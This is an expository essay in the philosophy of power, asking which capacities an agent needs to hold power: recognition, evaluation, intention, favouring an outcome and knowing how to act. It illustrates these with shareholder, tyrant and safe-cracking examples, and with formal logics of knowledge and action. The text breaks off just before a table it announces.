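# What an agent must be able to think, want and do in order to hold power

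## What is an agent's power, and which capacities are said to be needed for it?

Political and social philosophers largely agree that power is some kind of ability belonging to agents, beings that can have aims and act on them. A minister has the power to refuse a licence, and a landlord has the power to raise a rent. Most accounts extend power to organised groups such as states and trade unions. Philosophers disagree about what the holder of power must be able to think, want and do. A person in a position to settle a matter may not notice that she is, may notice but misjudge what the matter is worth to her, or may understand both and be unable to go through with it. Some philosophers would say that she holds power in all three cases but fails to use it, while others would say that she is well placed but does not hold power.

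### The power of agents

The word also has a much wider use. John Locke took power to be the ability to make or receive any change, and Lukes (2005), in *Power*, extends this to include the ability to resist change. On a definition this general, rocks and rivers have power. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, sets aside cases such as water's power to dissolve sugar. He also sets aside the less obvious case of a person who accidentally falls into a pond and displaces some water. Her body has the power to do that, just as a sack of sand does, but she does not have it as an agent.

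Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, calls the wide notion entity power and the narrow one agent power. On this account, the core of agent power is the capacity to obtain what one might want. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. The man's action helped cause the robbery, but he exercised no power in bringing it about, because he did not want it. An undercover police officer who shows a wallet to draw out a known mugger does exercise power, though the movements and the result are the same.

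To find out whether someone has power before an outcome occurs, Abizadeh asks whether it would occur if she favoured it. She need not actually favour it. John Stuart Mill deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it. The almsgiver also had the power to get himself robbed as long as there were muggers about, presumably without suspecting it. This core notion therefore allows for power that its holder has not noticed. Gilabert instead defines agents as having power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The word "voluntarily" makes the will part of the definition, and some definitions go further and require the holder to intend the effect.

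Philosophers also distinguish power-to, which relates an agent to an outcome, from power-over, which relates an agent to another agent. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) traces the two traditions and finds Thomas Hobbes near the source of both. In 1640 Hobbes wrote that power is simply the excess of one person's power above another's, which is power-over. In *Leviathan* (1651) he described power as a person's means to obtain some future apparent good, which is power-to. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known formula for power-over in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

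Many philosophers treat power-over as a kind of power-to, and Parietti (2015) gives a short argument for this in *On the Concept of Power*. Dahl's formula contains the word "can", and to say that A can get B to do something is to say that A has the power to get B to do it. Lukes's original theory dealt only with how some people secure the compliance of others, but he later accepted that power-over is a kind of power-to. If they are right, an agent must have every capacity that power-to requires in order to have power over anybody.

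Parietti also argues that defining power by what someone "can" do is circular. At best, such a definition gives the conditions under which we may say that someone has power. The same problem applies to a list of capacities, which might identify who holds power without explaining what power is.

### Holding power and using it

A company might have three shareholders: a brother and his business partner, who own 49 per cent each, and the brother's sister, who owns 2 per cent. Every decision needs a simple majority. The sister's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. But any two of the three make a majority, so formally her vote counts for as much as either of theirs.

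An observer who measures a person's power by searching meeting minutes for votes she has swung will conclude that she is powerless if she has never attended a meeting. This mistake confuses a power with its use. Parietti credits the philosopher Peter Morriss with its name, the "exercise fallacy". Lukes finds it in the political scientists, including Dahl, who equated power with winning when decisions come to a vote. Long before them, David Hume thought the distinction between a power and its exercise wholly frivolous. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to Dahl in 1962 that a powerful group may keep a proposal off the agenda, so that it never comes to a vote.

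Another observer might count shares and rank the sister far below the other two. Morriss called this the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of confusing power with the resources used to exercise it, such as money, votes or weapons. Lukes's example is the United States, which found in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq that having military superiority was not the same as having power.

The second fallacy is more open to dispute than the first. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, argues that reducing power to resources is no fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. What money can do, for instance, depends on how much of it other people have, so strategy is part of the concept of power. Relational measurement works well for the shares. A 2 per cent holding decides the vote whenever two holders of 49 per cent disagree, but it decides nothing if the other holdings are 60 and 38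 per cent. Comparing the sister's shares with the others' therefore gives their correct weight. But that weight would be the same whether a veteran investor or a four-year-old child owned them, and it is at least an open question whether the child would hold the same power.

The two fallacies set limits on any answer to that question. If resources were enough for power, their owner would need no capacities. If power existed only while it was being used, only people who had already noticed, judged and decided would have it. A plausible requirement has to include more than owning the shares, but not so much that the sister holds power only while her hand is raised.

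A person can be able to do something in a general or a specific sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet, because she has learned how and has often done it. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving. Morriss drew a similar distinction between "ability" and "ableness". The sister has a general ability to vote on company business all year. She has the specific ability to block a merger on the afternoon when the other two have split and the ballot paper is in front of her.

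Philosophers dispute which kind of ability is basic. Some hold that a specific ability is just a general one plus something further, such as an opportunity. On this view, the sister who has not noticed the split would seem to have everything she needs, unless having an opportunity requires noticing it.

The capacities can be general or specific too, and arguments about power often depend on which is meant. An observant person may be well able to notice a split but miss this one because the letter went astray. She meets the requirement if holding power takes only the general capacity to notice, but not if it takes actual noticing, which brings the requirement closer to the exercise fallacy.

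### Recognition, evaluation, appreciation and commitment

The usual reason for saying that an agent needs such capacities, though water does not, goes back to Aristotle. Fire burns dry wood when it touches it, but a rational agent may still choose not to act when all the external conditions are in place. Lukes, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, says that human powers are typically "two-way" in this sense. Kenny's own exception is a person who overhears a sentence in a language she knows and cannot help understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats understanding French differently from speaking it, but on another ground. It counts only speaking French as an ability, because abilities relate agents to actions and understanding a sentence is not typically an action. Where a power is two-way, something in the agent has to determine whether it is exercised, and the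 question is what that involves.

Four capacities cover most of what philosophers have said an agent needs in order to hold power. *Recognition* is noticing that a circumstance bears on one's goals. *Evaluation* is judging how far the circumstance would help or hinder a goal. *Appreciation* is grasping that the circumstance is fit to be used here and now, given one's means and other goals. *Commitment* is settling on a course of action, so that one will carry it out unless there is reason to reconsider. The first three are matters of thought, since they concern how the agent takes its situation to be, while commitment is a matter of the will.

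Each of them can fail while the others work. Suppose a merger comes to a vote. The brother supports it, the partner opposes it, and it would in fact make the sister's shares worthless.

In one version of the story, she assumes that the two men agree, as they always have, and throws the papers away unread, so she does not recognise the split. In another, she knows about the split but evaluates the merger wrongly. She believes it will double the value of her shares, so she votes in favour. Her vote decides the matter, and the merger she voted for ruins her.

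A failure of appreciation is harder to picture because it looks so much like a failure to notice. Suppose she knows the men have split and rightly fears the merger, but has always thought of her shares as a source of dividends. She spends the week wondering which lawyer might stop the deal. She has all the facts about the vote but does not realize that she can use it.

Lastly, she may see all of this and walk into the meeting determined to vote no, but find that she cannot do it with her brother across the table.

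In which of these versions does she hold the power to block the merger? The company's rules are the same in all four, and so is the effect a "no" from her would have. But there are reasons to treat them differently. A telephone call would fix the problem in the first version, while no amount of information would fix it in the last. And the sister who misjudges the merger is in one sense the most effective of the four, because only she both tries to settle the vote and succeeds.

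Some definitions of power include some of the listed capacities. In *Reframing Power*, Busch-Jensen (2026) adopts a definition from Parietti's later work: a person has power when she has possibilities for effective action and represents them to herself as possibilities. Busch-Jensen adds that these possibilities must be relevant, meaning that they matter to her. The sister who threw the papers away would not meet the representation condition, and the one who went looking for a lawyer probably wouldn't either. Relevance is similar to evaluation but weaker, because the merger matters to the sister even when she is quite wrong about what it will do. The definition has no separate condition for the will, but Busch-Jensen also holds that a person who acts from necessity, with no possibility of doing otherwise, has no power. This may apply to the sister who cannot oppose her brother.

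### What the concept is for

How much we should require of an agent before saying it has power may depend on why we want to know who has power. Lukes remarks that in all the writing on power he could find only one author, Morriss, who had asked what we need the concept for. Morriss distinguished a practical, a moral and an evaluative use.

In practical life we need to know what we can do ourselves and what others can do for us or to us. Morriss cites the political theorist Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. Lukes adds that we want to know both an official's formal powers and what the official could really do, given what we know of his situation and character. The partner who hopes to stop the merger can ring the sister who has not noticed the split and tell her about it, so she is more useful to him than the sister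 who cannot vote against her brother. For someone planning to make use of a sister's vote, then, her commitment seems to matter more than her recognition. But recognition matters when she asks what she can do herself, since an option that has not occurred to her cannot enter into her plans.

The moral use concerns responsibility. The political theorist Terence Ball held that calling someone powerful means assigning them responsibility for bringing about, or failing to bring about, outcomes that affect other people's interests. Morriss thought the connection was "essentially negative", in that people can escape responsibility by showing, for example with an alibi, that they lacked the power. Lukes thinks this does not go far enough. He considers the powerful to be those whom we can hold responsible for significant outcomes, even if they did not intend or foresee those outcomes, or did not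 act at all.

Suppose two hundred people will also lose their jobs in the merger. If power requires actual recognition, the sister who threw the papers away can say she had no power to save those jobs, and her carelessness becomes her excuse. That is a strong reason to require only that she could have noticed, when blame is at stake. It is much less clear whether "I could not face my brother" is a real excuse or a fault like carelessness.

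When we use the concept of power evaluatively, we judge a whole society by the extent and distribution of power within it. Morriss distinguishes two complaints about a society. Its people may lack the power to meet their own needs and wants, or they may be subject to the power of others, and either can happen without the other. He condemns a society if its people would have had more power under different arrangements, even if nobody intended or foresaw the harm. Lukes doubts that the two complaints can be separated so neatly. A shortage of decent, affordable housing may result from the uncoordinated choices of renters, lenders, developers and planners, but usually some politicians could relieve it and do not, and he counts them as powerful for that reason.

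For this purpose, a demanding list of capacities can be an advantage. If a city gives every tenant a legal right to challenge a rent increase but publishes the fact only in a language that few tenants read, a critic who considers only the right will conclude that the tenants have power. A critic who also requires recognition will conclude that they have none, and will blame the city. The requirement that excused the careless shareholder therefore gives the tenants grounds for complaint.

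One might conclude that there are several concepts of power, each with its own requirements for who can hold it. Morriss leans this way when he observes that the CIA and a fervent democrat want to know different things about a society, and that people who measure power for different purposes need not contradict each other. Lukes grants that purposes differ, but holds that some disputes remain after everyone has stated their purpose. People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about where power lies. He takes them to be contesting a single concept, and the political consequences depend on who wins.

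## Must the agent be able to intend what its power brings about?

Many well-known definitions of power refer to the holder's will. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. In his 1938 book *Power*, Bertrand Russell defined it as the production of intended effects. The sociologist Dennis Wrong adapted Russell's definition, describing power as the capacity of some people to produce intended and foreseen effects on others.

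By any of these definitions, a river has no power over the village it floods, because it has no aims. But they also seem to leave out much of what powerful people do. A minister who cuts a benefit to save money may leave thousands of families hungry without intending to. Most of us would see their hunger as a sign of how powerful she is.

### Will, intention and wanting

Weber's definition requires an agent to have a will and to be able to carry it out even if others resist. Forst (2015) objects in *Noumenal Power* that this makes one kind of power the model for all power. People also have power when they form a common will and govern themselves by it, not only when they get their way in a conflict. Weber himself found his notion "amorphous" and preferred to study rule, where a definite set of people are likely to follow an order.

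Russell's word "production", read literally, implies that power exists only while someone is using it, which is the exercise fallacy. Wrong's word "capacity" avoids this. It also means that an agent must be able to intend an effect to hold the power to cause it, but must actually intend the effect only when using that power. The minister did not intend the hunger, so by Wrong's definition she did not use a power to cause it. But she could have cut the same benefit in order to make people hungry, and it would have worked, so she had the power to make them hungry.

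Russell wanted a concept of power that allowed comparisons. If two people have similar desires, the one who achieves all that the other does, and more, has more power. This comparison fails when their successes differ in kind. Russell imagined two artists who both want to paint good pictures and to become rich. One paints good pictures and the other becomes rich, and there is no way to estimate which has more power.

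Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, defines power by what would happen if the agent wanted something, whether or not she does want it. In its basic form, his definition says that an agent has power over an issue, such as whether a bill passes, when the bill would pass if she wanted it to and would not pass if she wanted it not to. Both conditions are needed. The sun will rise tomorrow if she wants it to, but she has no power over the sunrise, because it would also happen if she wanted it not to.

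Abizadeh discusses an example, which he traces to Goldman, of a farmer whose machine can make it rain on a dry day but cannot prevent rain. On a day that would otherwise be dry, both of Goldman's statements are true of the farmer. On a day when rain is coming anyway, she will get rain whatever she wants, so by those statements she has no power over whether it rains. Abizadeh thinks she still has the power to ensure that it rains, and that she exercises it by standing ready to use the machine if rain doesn't come. The two conclusions are compatible if having power over an issue requires more than being able to ensure one outcome.

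According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Brian Barry also defined power in terms of desire, as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. He distinguished this from luck, the probability of getting what one wants without trying. He called the amount by which trying raises that probability "decisiveness". If the farmer wants rain, the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of it and her machine never fails, her luck is 70 per cent and her decisiveness is 30 per cent.

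In *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, Lovett (2024) gives a definition of power over other people that has the same two-sided form as Goldman's. Person A has power over person B insofar as A's trying to get B to do something makes B more likely to do it, and A's trying to stop B makes B less likely to do it.

It matters whether a definition of power refers to what the agent wants or to what the agent tries to do. Suppose you could win a fortune tonight by gambling online and then pay many people to do as you liked. If you wanted them to do something, you might gamble first, and they would eventually do it. But if you tried to influence them now, without the money, you would have little effect, and Lovett concludes that you do not yet have much power over them. Trying is also closer to intending than wanting is, because a person can want something without trying to get it.

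Goldman did not think wanting was enough by itself. Abizadeh lists him among the philosophers who hold that power must work through the agent's actions. Goldman's two statements therefore describe someone whose wants lead to actions and whose actions lead to the outcome. The statements may be true of a person who could never bring herself to want the outcome, but that is a problem about the will rather than the aim of the action.

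### Moving people by reasons or by force

Forst includes the intention requirement in a theory of how power affects the people subject to it. He defines power as A's capacity to motivate B to think or do something that B would not otherwise have thought or done. He calls this power "noumenal" because it works through what Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons. The term comes from Kant, but Forst does not adopt Kant's metaphysics. B is subject to A's power when B acts on a reason that A has supplied, in the way A intended.

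The reason need not be a good one. A sound argument, a seductive speech and a gun pointed at someone's head can all give people reasons to act. If a crowd stops fearing a tank, Forst holds that the tank still has physical force over them but no longer has power. Similarly, a kidnapper whose threats nobody takes seriously any more can still kill his hostage, but Forst regards the killing as a sign that he has lost power.

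Suppose A handcuffs B and carries her away. B does nothing, and A moves her as he might move a stone. Forst concludes that A exercises physical force over B but no power, which is the most disputed part of the theory. He adds that such cases rarely occur in isolation, since people usually use force to frighten the victim or those watching.

Gilabert thinks that any theory of power should include the power to kill or imprison someone, which Forst leaves out. We ordinarily call this ability power. Also, your threat to kill me moves me only if I am convinced that you can kill me, so the power that works through my reasons depends on a power that doesn't work through them.

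This second argument proves less than Gilabert needs. A robber can frighten people just as effectively with an unloaded gun, so a threat's success depends on what the victim believes, not on whether the robber can carry it out. But the victim believes that he is able to shoot her, and it would be odd to deny that this ability would be a power if he had it.

Gilabert has a stronger case in the dictator who buys rifles and builds prisons simply to get rid of dissidents. If the dictator shoots one protester to deter another, he influences the second protester through her reasons. He doesn't influence the first through hers, but he intentionally puts her in a condition she would not have put herself in.

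Lovett describes a case that seems to support Forst. A dictator threatens to torture a dissident unless she confesses and names her fellow conspirators, and she refuses. The dictator can still make her life much worse, but because she defies him, he has not subjugated her will to his. Lovett is asking only which kind of power puts one person beneath another, and he accepts that there are other notions of power. One can therefore agree with him about the dissident and with Gilabert about the rifles. Whether the dictator can make her comply may matter to a theory of domination, but her family also needs to know whether he can kill her.

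Gilabert defines power by the holder's voluntary control over an outcome, and drops the requirement that power work through the reasoning of those subject to it. The holder may exercise this control through another agent, a thing or itself. A person with great self-discipline, for instance, has more power over herself than someone who cannot stick to a plan. Such power comes in degrees. For example, two players may both be able to win a game although one is more likely to.

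This definition still requires intentional agency, but only of whoever holds the power. Gilabert says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to be or act in ways A intends, though he allows that the intention may be unconscious. His reason is that we use the concept of power to work out what people ought to do, so it should cover the difference they can make by choosing. This is a good reason to require that the holder be able to aim at an outcome, but it gives little support to the further claim that she uses her power only when she aims at it.

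Forst and Gilabert agree that social structures, such as a system of property rights, do not hold power. A structure has no intentions and determines nothing voluntarily. Gilabert describes structures as the results of past actions and relationships, and says that they still matter because they give some people power over others. A capitalist can use his legal control of a factory to get people without property to work for a wage on his terms. The workers can use their right to withhold their labour, and they have more bargaining power if the law lets them form a union. The property system therefore helps explain how much power each side has.

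Some critics think this gives structures too small a role. *Is Power Noumenal in Nature* mentions a recurrent objection, made by Hayward and Azmanova among others, that Forst cannot account for structural power because he treats all power as a relation between agents. In *Noumenal Power. Reply to Critics*, Forst concedes that he had not said precisely enough what he meant by "structure". But these critics conflate two claims. A person may have power because of her place in a structure, including power she never set out to use, but it does not follow that the structure itself has power. To show that the structure also has agent power, the critics would have to show that it can have aims.

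### Favouring an outcome without intending it

The case of the minister who left families hungry is still a problem for anyone who ties the use of power to intention. In *Power and Intention*, White (1971) argued that the debate about intention overestimates how much reasoning goes into human behaviour. White proposed that a person who exercises power normally needs only a "favorable attitude" to the effects, and chose "favorable" for its generality. A person can be glad of an effect, or hope for it, without having planned it. White also thought that such a general condition made a precise analysis of power impossible.

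Abizadeh tries to make the same idea precise by proposing three tests for agential power, his term for power that works through intentional action.

The *welcome test* has two versions. After an event, we ask whether the agent favoured the outcome. Before it, we ask whether the outcome would occur if she favoured it. The almsgiver fails the first version and passes the second, so he had a power that he did not use. Suppose a would-be leader orders a crowd to march and they shout their refusal. She caused the shouting, but she also fails the first version, so she did not exercise power over the crowd.

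The second version contains only one of Goldman's two statements. Taken alone, it would give everyone the power to make the sun rise. The *intentional action test* prevents this for agential power by requiring that the outcome come about by way of the agent's intentional actions. These are actions that contain an intention, such as the almsgiver's intention to take out his wallet. The almsgiver passes this test, so passing it is not enough for an exercise of power. (Abizadeh thinks there is also a kind of power, elicitory power, that does not need this test.)

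Suppose the almsgiver has insured his wallet for more than it is worth and is secretly pleased when the thief takes it. He passes both earlier tests, but he took out the wallet to help a beggar, and his pleasure at losing it had nothing to do with that. The *linkage test* rules out such coincidences by requiring that the agent's favouring the outcome help to explain the intention she acted on. The almsgiver would have passed this test if he had reached for his wallet because he wanted the insurance money.

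Abizadeh argues that an agent can pass the linkage test without intending the outcome, though intending it is the simplest way. His first example, in the style of the Roman playwright Plautus, is a master whose household god has arranged things so that whenever he tries to treat his slave badly he treats her well, and vice versa. While the master does not know this, he never gets what he wants and never exercises power over how she fares. Once he notices the pattern, he tries to treat her well when he wants her to suffer, and she suffers. Abizadeh says the master still does not intend her suffering, because he acts on an intention to treat her well. But his wish to see her suffer directly explains that intention, so he exercises power.

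Someone who holds that power requires intended effects could answer that the master does intend her to suffer, but by a roundabout method, much as a driver whose steering is reversed might turn the wheel left to go right. It is also doubtful that he can intend to treat her well once he knows that the attempt will fail. The example shows that an intention can have a different object from the wish behind it, but it does not show that the result was unintended.

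Abizadeh's case of a film mogul is harder to answer in this way. The mogul uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. As unintended results, women in the industry come to fear him and defer to his artistic judgment on set, and years later he goes to prison. He wants the deference but not the prison sentence. His wish for deference does not cause him to coerce anyone, so the link is weaker than in the master's case. Abizadeh finds the link in a more general preference for subordinating women, which includes the wish for deference and helps explain what the mogul intends. On this account, the mogul exercises power in creating the culture of deference but not in bringing about his own imprisonment.

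This result seems right, and a definition based on intended effects would miss it. But the result depends on how broadly we describe the mogul's general preference. If that preference were just to get his own way, almost any by-product that pleased him would be an instance of it, and the lucky almsgiver could claim a similar link. The test needs a limit on how general the preference can be, and Abizadeh does not supply one.

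### Favouring whatever one brings about

Drawing on White, Abizadeh next describes a prime minister who faces so much uncertainty that she cannot reliably predict what any of her possible actions would bring about. She therefore intends no particular consequence beyond the action itself. If power required intended effects, she would have no power to bring about anything further, which Abizadeh finds absurd given her office.

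One might reply that the prime minister has a general intention to advance her objectives. Abizadeh answers that she may not, since she may be acting out of habit, following a rule of thumb or doing her duty by the proper procedure. A defender of the intention requirement might still point to more immediate effects, because a prime minister who signs an order usually intends it to take effect and officials to obey it, even if she has no idea what it will do to employment. The example counts against the requirement only if we also stipulate that she does not intend these effects.

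Abizadeh then makes the case harder by supposing that she does not care which of the possible consequences occurs. He argues that she may still favour the fact that whatever happens will happen through her, which he calls favouring her own "power efficacy". She favours a package of her action, its effectiveness and its consequences, and her attitude to the package helps explain why she acts.

Abizadeh applies the same idea to a tyrant whose only objective is to carry out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant does not care what becomes of his subjects, although their well-being depends entirely on what he does. Abizadeh says the tyrant exercises immense power over them because he favours his own actions and their efficacy. An agent can exercise power even in bringing about consequences she regrets, provided the regret does not outweigh what she favours about acting. People in the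 upper classes who foresee that their conduct helps keep others poor may exercise power in this way. The minister who cut the benefit can too, if she favours the cut and its efficacy despite the hunger it causes.

One objection is that almost anyone could now pass the linkage test, because most people like to feel that they make a difference. Suppose that the almsgiver gives partly because he enjoys being someone whose actions matter. A pickpocket sees the almsgiver's wallet and steals a few coins from it. The almsgiver is annoyed, but he would gladly give alms again even if it meant losing the same amount to theft. He seems to favour the whole outcome, including the theft, yet it would be strange to say that he exercised power over the pickpocket.

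Abizadeh might reply that liking to make a difference is too vague, because the agent has to favour being effective in bringing about this particular set of outcomes. The almsgiver wanted to be effective in helping the beggar and had no such attitude to the theft. This reply handles the example, but it makes the account partly circular. Whether an action counts as an exercise of power over an outcome now depends on whether the agent favours its being an exercise of power over that outcome. She can favour this only if there is already some sense in which the outcome would be her doing.

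The condition can also be too hard to meet. Imagine a humbler tyrant who obeys the same adviser and issues the same decrees, but wants only to obey and would be just as content if the decrees had no effect. By the linkage test, he exercises no power over his subjects because he does not favour his own efficacy. That is hard to believe, since his subjects still starve or prosper by his decrees.

These difficulties concern the use of power and do not affect whether either tyrant has it. If either came to favour his subjects' prosperity, he would change his decrees and his subjects would prosper. That satisfies the welcome test before the event, and his new preference would explain the intentional actions that brought the outcome about. Both tyrants therefore have the power to make their subjects prosper, whatever we decide about the famine they have already caused.

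If these more modest tests are right, power that works through action still requires two capacities. The agent must be able to prefer some outcomes to others, and it must be able to act on intentions that those preferences explain. It does not have to intend every outcome it uses its power to produce, overcome resistance, or work through other people's reasons. Rivers and property systems lack both capacities, but a four-year-old shareholder may well have them. She can want a merger stopped and raise her hand because she wants it stopped. If she lacks the power that a veteran investor would have with the same shares, it must be because she lacks something other than these two capacities.

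The prime minister may also lack knowledge of what her decisions will bring about. Suppose one of them happens to halve unemployment. By the linkage test, she may have exercised power in halving it. But if she had favoured halving unemployment beforehand, it would probably not have happened, because she did not know which decision would do it. By the welcome test, then, she did not have the power to halve it, so she seems to have exercised a power she never held. To avoid that conclusion, one must either deny that she exercised power over unemployment or say that she had the power all along but did not know how to use it.

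## Must the agent know how to bring the outcome about?

The prime minister who halves unemployment by luck is much like a thief who guesses the combination of a safe, which is a simpler case. Suppose the combination is 417. The thief is alone with the safe, the dial turns freely, and the door would open if he dialled 417, but he does not know the number. Can he open the safe?

Peter Morriss distinguished two senses of ability, which give opposite answers. In the *non-epistemic* sense, people are able to bring about an outcome if some act open to them would produce it, whether or not they know that it would. In the *epistemic* sense, they must also know how to do so. The thief has only the non-epistemic ability to open the safe, because he can dial 417 but doesn't know that it is the combination.

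The non-epistemic sense is useful for working out what a piece of information would change. If the number leaks, the bank has to worry about the thief beside the safe, but not about his partner, who is stuck outside the building. For most other purposes, this sense is much too broad. In this sense, anyone with a keyboard can type the password to a stranger's bank account, and anyone who can speak can say the words that would win over a jury. If power were non-epistemic ability, a skilled barrister would have hardly any more power in court than the rest of us.

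### Knowing that there is a way

The thief is not completely ignorant. He knows that a three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations and that one of them opens the safe. So he knows that there is a sequence that opens it, but there is no sequence that he knows opens it. The difference lies in the order of "knows" and "there is":

K ∃s Opens(s): the thief *knows* that *there is* a sequence s that opens the safe.

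∃s K Opens(s): *there is* a sequence s that the thief *knows* opens the safe.

Logicians call his knowledge of the sequence *de dicto* in the first case and *de re* in the second. He knows what to dial only if his knowledge is *de re*.

Computer scientists had to account for this difference when they tried to describe what a planning agent can do. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observed that most work on planning assumed complete knowledge of the situation. An agent without complete knowledge has to consider whether it has the information to carry out a plan, as well as whether the physical prerequisites are met.

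The same problem arose in the logic of strategies. Alternating-time Temporal Logic, introduced in 1997, has formulas for the claim that a group can ensure an outcome whatever everyone else does. It assumes that agents always know the current state of the world. In 2002 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added operators for knowledge, but under the combined logic, agents could still count as having strategies they could not follow. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) proposed two revisions and pointed out that an agent may know that he has a suitable strategy without knowing the strategy itself.

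Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of a banker, a robber and a vault that locks the robber in if he types a wrong code. Consider the rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001", and so on for every code. The combined logic accepted this rule as a strategy, so it implied that the robber could open the safe. But the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is, and people cannot follow a rule that requires different actions in situations they cannot tell apart.

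Jamroga and Ågotnes show that it is not enough for a strategy to prescribe the same action in all such situations. Suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and goes to lunch. The strategy "Type 23087, regardless of anything" prescribes the same action in every situation, and it would succeed. The robber knows that some strategy of this sort would succeed, but not which one. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that he can open the safe for sure only if a single strategy works in every situation he cannot distinguish from the actual one. Typing 23087 works in just one of the 100,000 situations he has to consider. They call the knowledge he lacks "constructive", after the view in mathematics that one must find or construct an object to prove that it exists.

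However, *de re* knowledge is not sufficient for power. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) describes a game in which player A chooses a value, player B chooses one without seeing A's choice, and A wins if the two match. B knows that there is a winning reply but not which one it is. A knows which reply would beat her, but only B can make it.

The knowledge and the ability to act can also belong to different people who cooperate. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a production plan, which its own staff then carry out. The thief might have an accomplice inside the bank who will read him the number when he rings her. Before the call, he doesn't know which number opens the safe, but he knows that ringing her and dialling what she reads out will open it. So he needs to know a plan *de re*, and the plan can include steps for finding out the rest.

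### Guessing

One such plan requires no help. If the lock allows unlimited attempts and each takes the thief ten seconds, he can try every combination in under three hours. He then knows a way to open the safe even though he doesn't know the number. So whether his ignorance leaves him without power depends on how many attempts he gets.

His chance is 1 in 1,000 with one attempt and 1 in 100 with ten different attempts. Partial knowledge also raises his chance. If he has seen the manager dial the first digit, 100 combinations remain, so a single attempt gives him the same chance as ten attempts without that knowledge. If he knows that the digits are 1, 4 and 7 but not their order, only six combinations remain.

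Buying a lottery ticket raises one's chance of winning, but few people would say that it gives the buyer a little power to win the lottery. This is a reason to doubt that each of these thieves has some power over the safe, in proportion to his chance of opening it. Barry's measure of decisiveness, the difference that trying makes to the chance of success, does support that proportional view. For the thief with a single blind guess, it is one thousandth.

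Weatherson's chapter *Power* (2024) explains why a guess seems different. In the chapter's example, Lupin is holding a phone whose passcode is 220348. Even if he doesn't know the passcode, he could make the finger movements of typing it. If he does know it, he can unlock the phone deliberately, as a rational action rather than a lucky guess. Weatherson adds that saying Lupin can unlock the phone means that he has a method that would unlock it if he used it, not just that he might unlock it, since anyone might by hitting random numbers.

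By that standard, the thief with ten attempts cannot open the safe and the thief with a thousand can. This seems the right way to use the word "can", but the probabilities still matter. A bank that allows ten attempts is ten times as likely to lose its money to a blind guesser as a bank that allows one, although neither guesser has a sure method. We could reasonably say that power over an outcome comes in degrees, and that "can" applies only near the top of the scale.

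Weatherson also argues that how much evidence a person needs in order to know something depends on which questions the person is, and should be, trying to settle. If power requires knowledge, the bank could then take away the thief's power to open the safe just by introducing a penalty for mistakes. Suppose he finds a smudged scrap of paper that seems to read 417. The scrap may be enough for him to know the number when he is deciding what to dial first on a lock that allows many attempts, but not when he is deciding whether to risk his only attempt in a vault that would lock him in if he got it wrong. Taking away power this way is a fair description of what a deterrent does, but it is awkward here because 417 would open the safe in either vault.

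In *The Power of Knowledge*, Târziu (2025) treats the connection between knowledge and power as a matter of probability, claiming only that a person who knows a fact is at least as likely to gain power as one who does not. Târziu sets political power aside and asks how knowledge helps people deal effectively with the world. A lifelong Parisian who knows the shortcuts is better placed in the city than a tourist who has read nothing about it. But knowledge does not guarantee an advantage. One driver knows when the traffic is bad and plans every day to leave earlier, but puts it off and is late for work. A customer who enters a bank during a robbery knows what needs to be done, but only the police can do it.

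Târziu measures this power as the number of useful actions that a person knows about and can perform, divided by the number of useful actions possible in the situation. If there are four ways into the safe and the thief knows only about drilling, which he can do, his power is 1/4. But people can count only the actions they know about, so he will feel that he has complete power. If he then reads the manual and learns of the other three ways, none of which he can use, his power stays at 1/4 and his sense of power falls to match it. Târziu gives a similar explanation for why people who learn more about climate change may feel more helpless.

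But the fraction doesn't measure whether the thief can open the safe. If his drill never fails, he can open it every time, and the three methods he cannot use make no difference. The claim about probability also seems to need an exception, because learning a fact about the safe can make the thief less able to open it. Suppose he knows the combination and has steady hands, but then learns that the safe is full of unstable explosives and trembles too much to turn the dial.

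### Power in a logic of belief and action

Lorini, Herzig and colleagues (2007), in *Grounding power on actions and mental attitudes*, build the knowledge requirement into a formal definition of power. Their logic has operators for what agents believe, what they have decided to pursue and what they do. Let i be the thief, a the act of dialling 417, and φ the statement that the safe is open. The main formulas then read as follows:

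- Belᵢφ: the thief believes that the safe is open.
- Goalᵢφ: the thief has decided to pursue the safe's being open.
- ⟨i:a⟩⊤: the thief dials 417. (The formula [i:a]⊥ means that he does not.)
- [i:a]φ: the safe is open after any occasion on which he dials 417.
- Doesᵢφ: the thief brings it about, by some act, that the safe is open.
- Xφ: the safe will be open at the next moment.
- □φ and ◇φ: φ holds whatever everyone chooses to do, and φ holds for at least one combination of everyone's choices.

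They also write Kᵢφ for "the thief correctly believes that φ", which means that he believes it and it is true.

Lorini and colleagues reach their definition by correcting simpler ones, starting with Kᵢ◇Doesᵢφ, which means that the thief correctly believes he can get the safe open. Under this formula, people would also have power over things that will be true whatever they do, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Lorini and colleagues therefore add Kᵢ¬□Xφ, which means that the agent correctly believes the outcome is not inevitable.

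The result is still too weak, as they show with a man facing two doors. He knows that there is treasure behind one of them, but not which. He correctly believes that he can get the treasure, since he can open either door, and that he might not get it. But he cannot correctly believe of either door that opening it will get him the treasure. The thief has the same problem with a thousand options. The solution is to change the order of the operators from Kᵢ◇ to ◇Kᵢ, so that it must be possible for the agent to act in a way that he correctly believes will bring about the outcome.

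The table gives the resulting definitions, with j standing for the bank manager.

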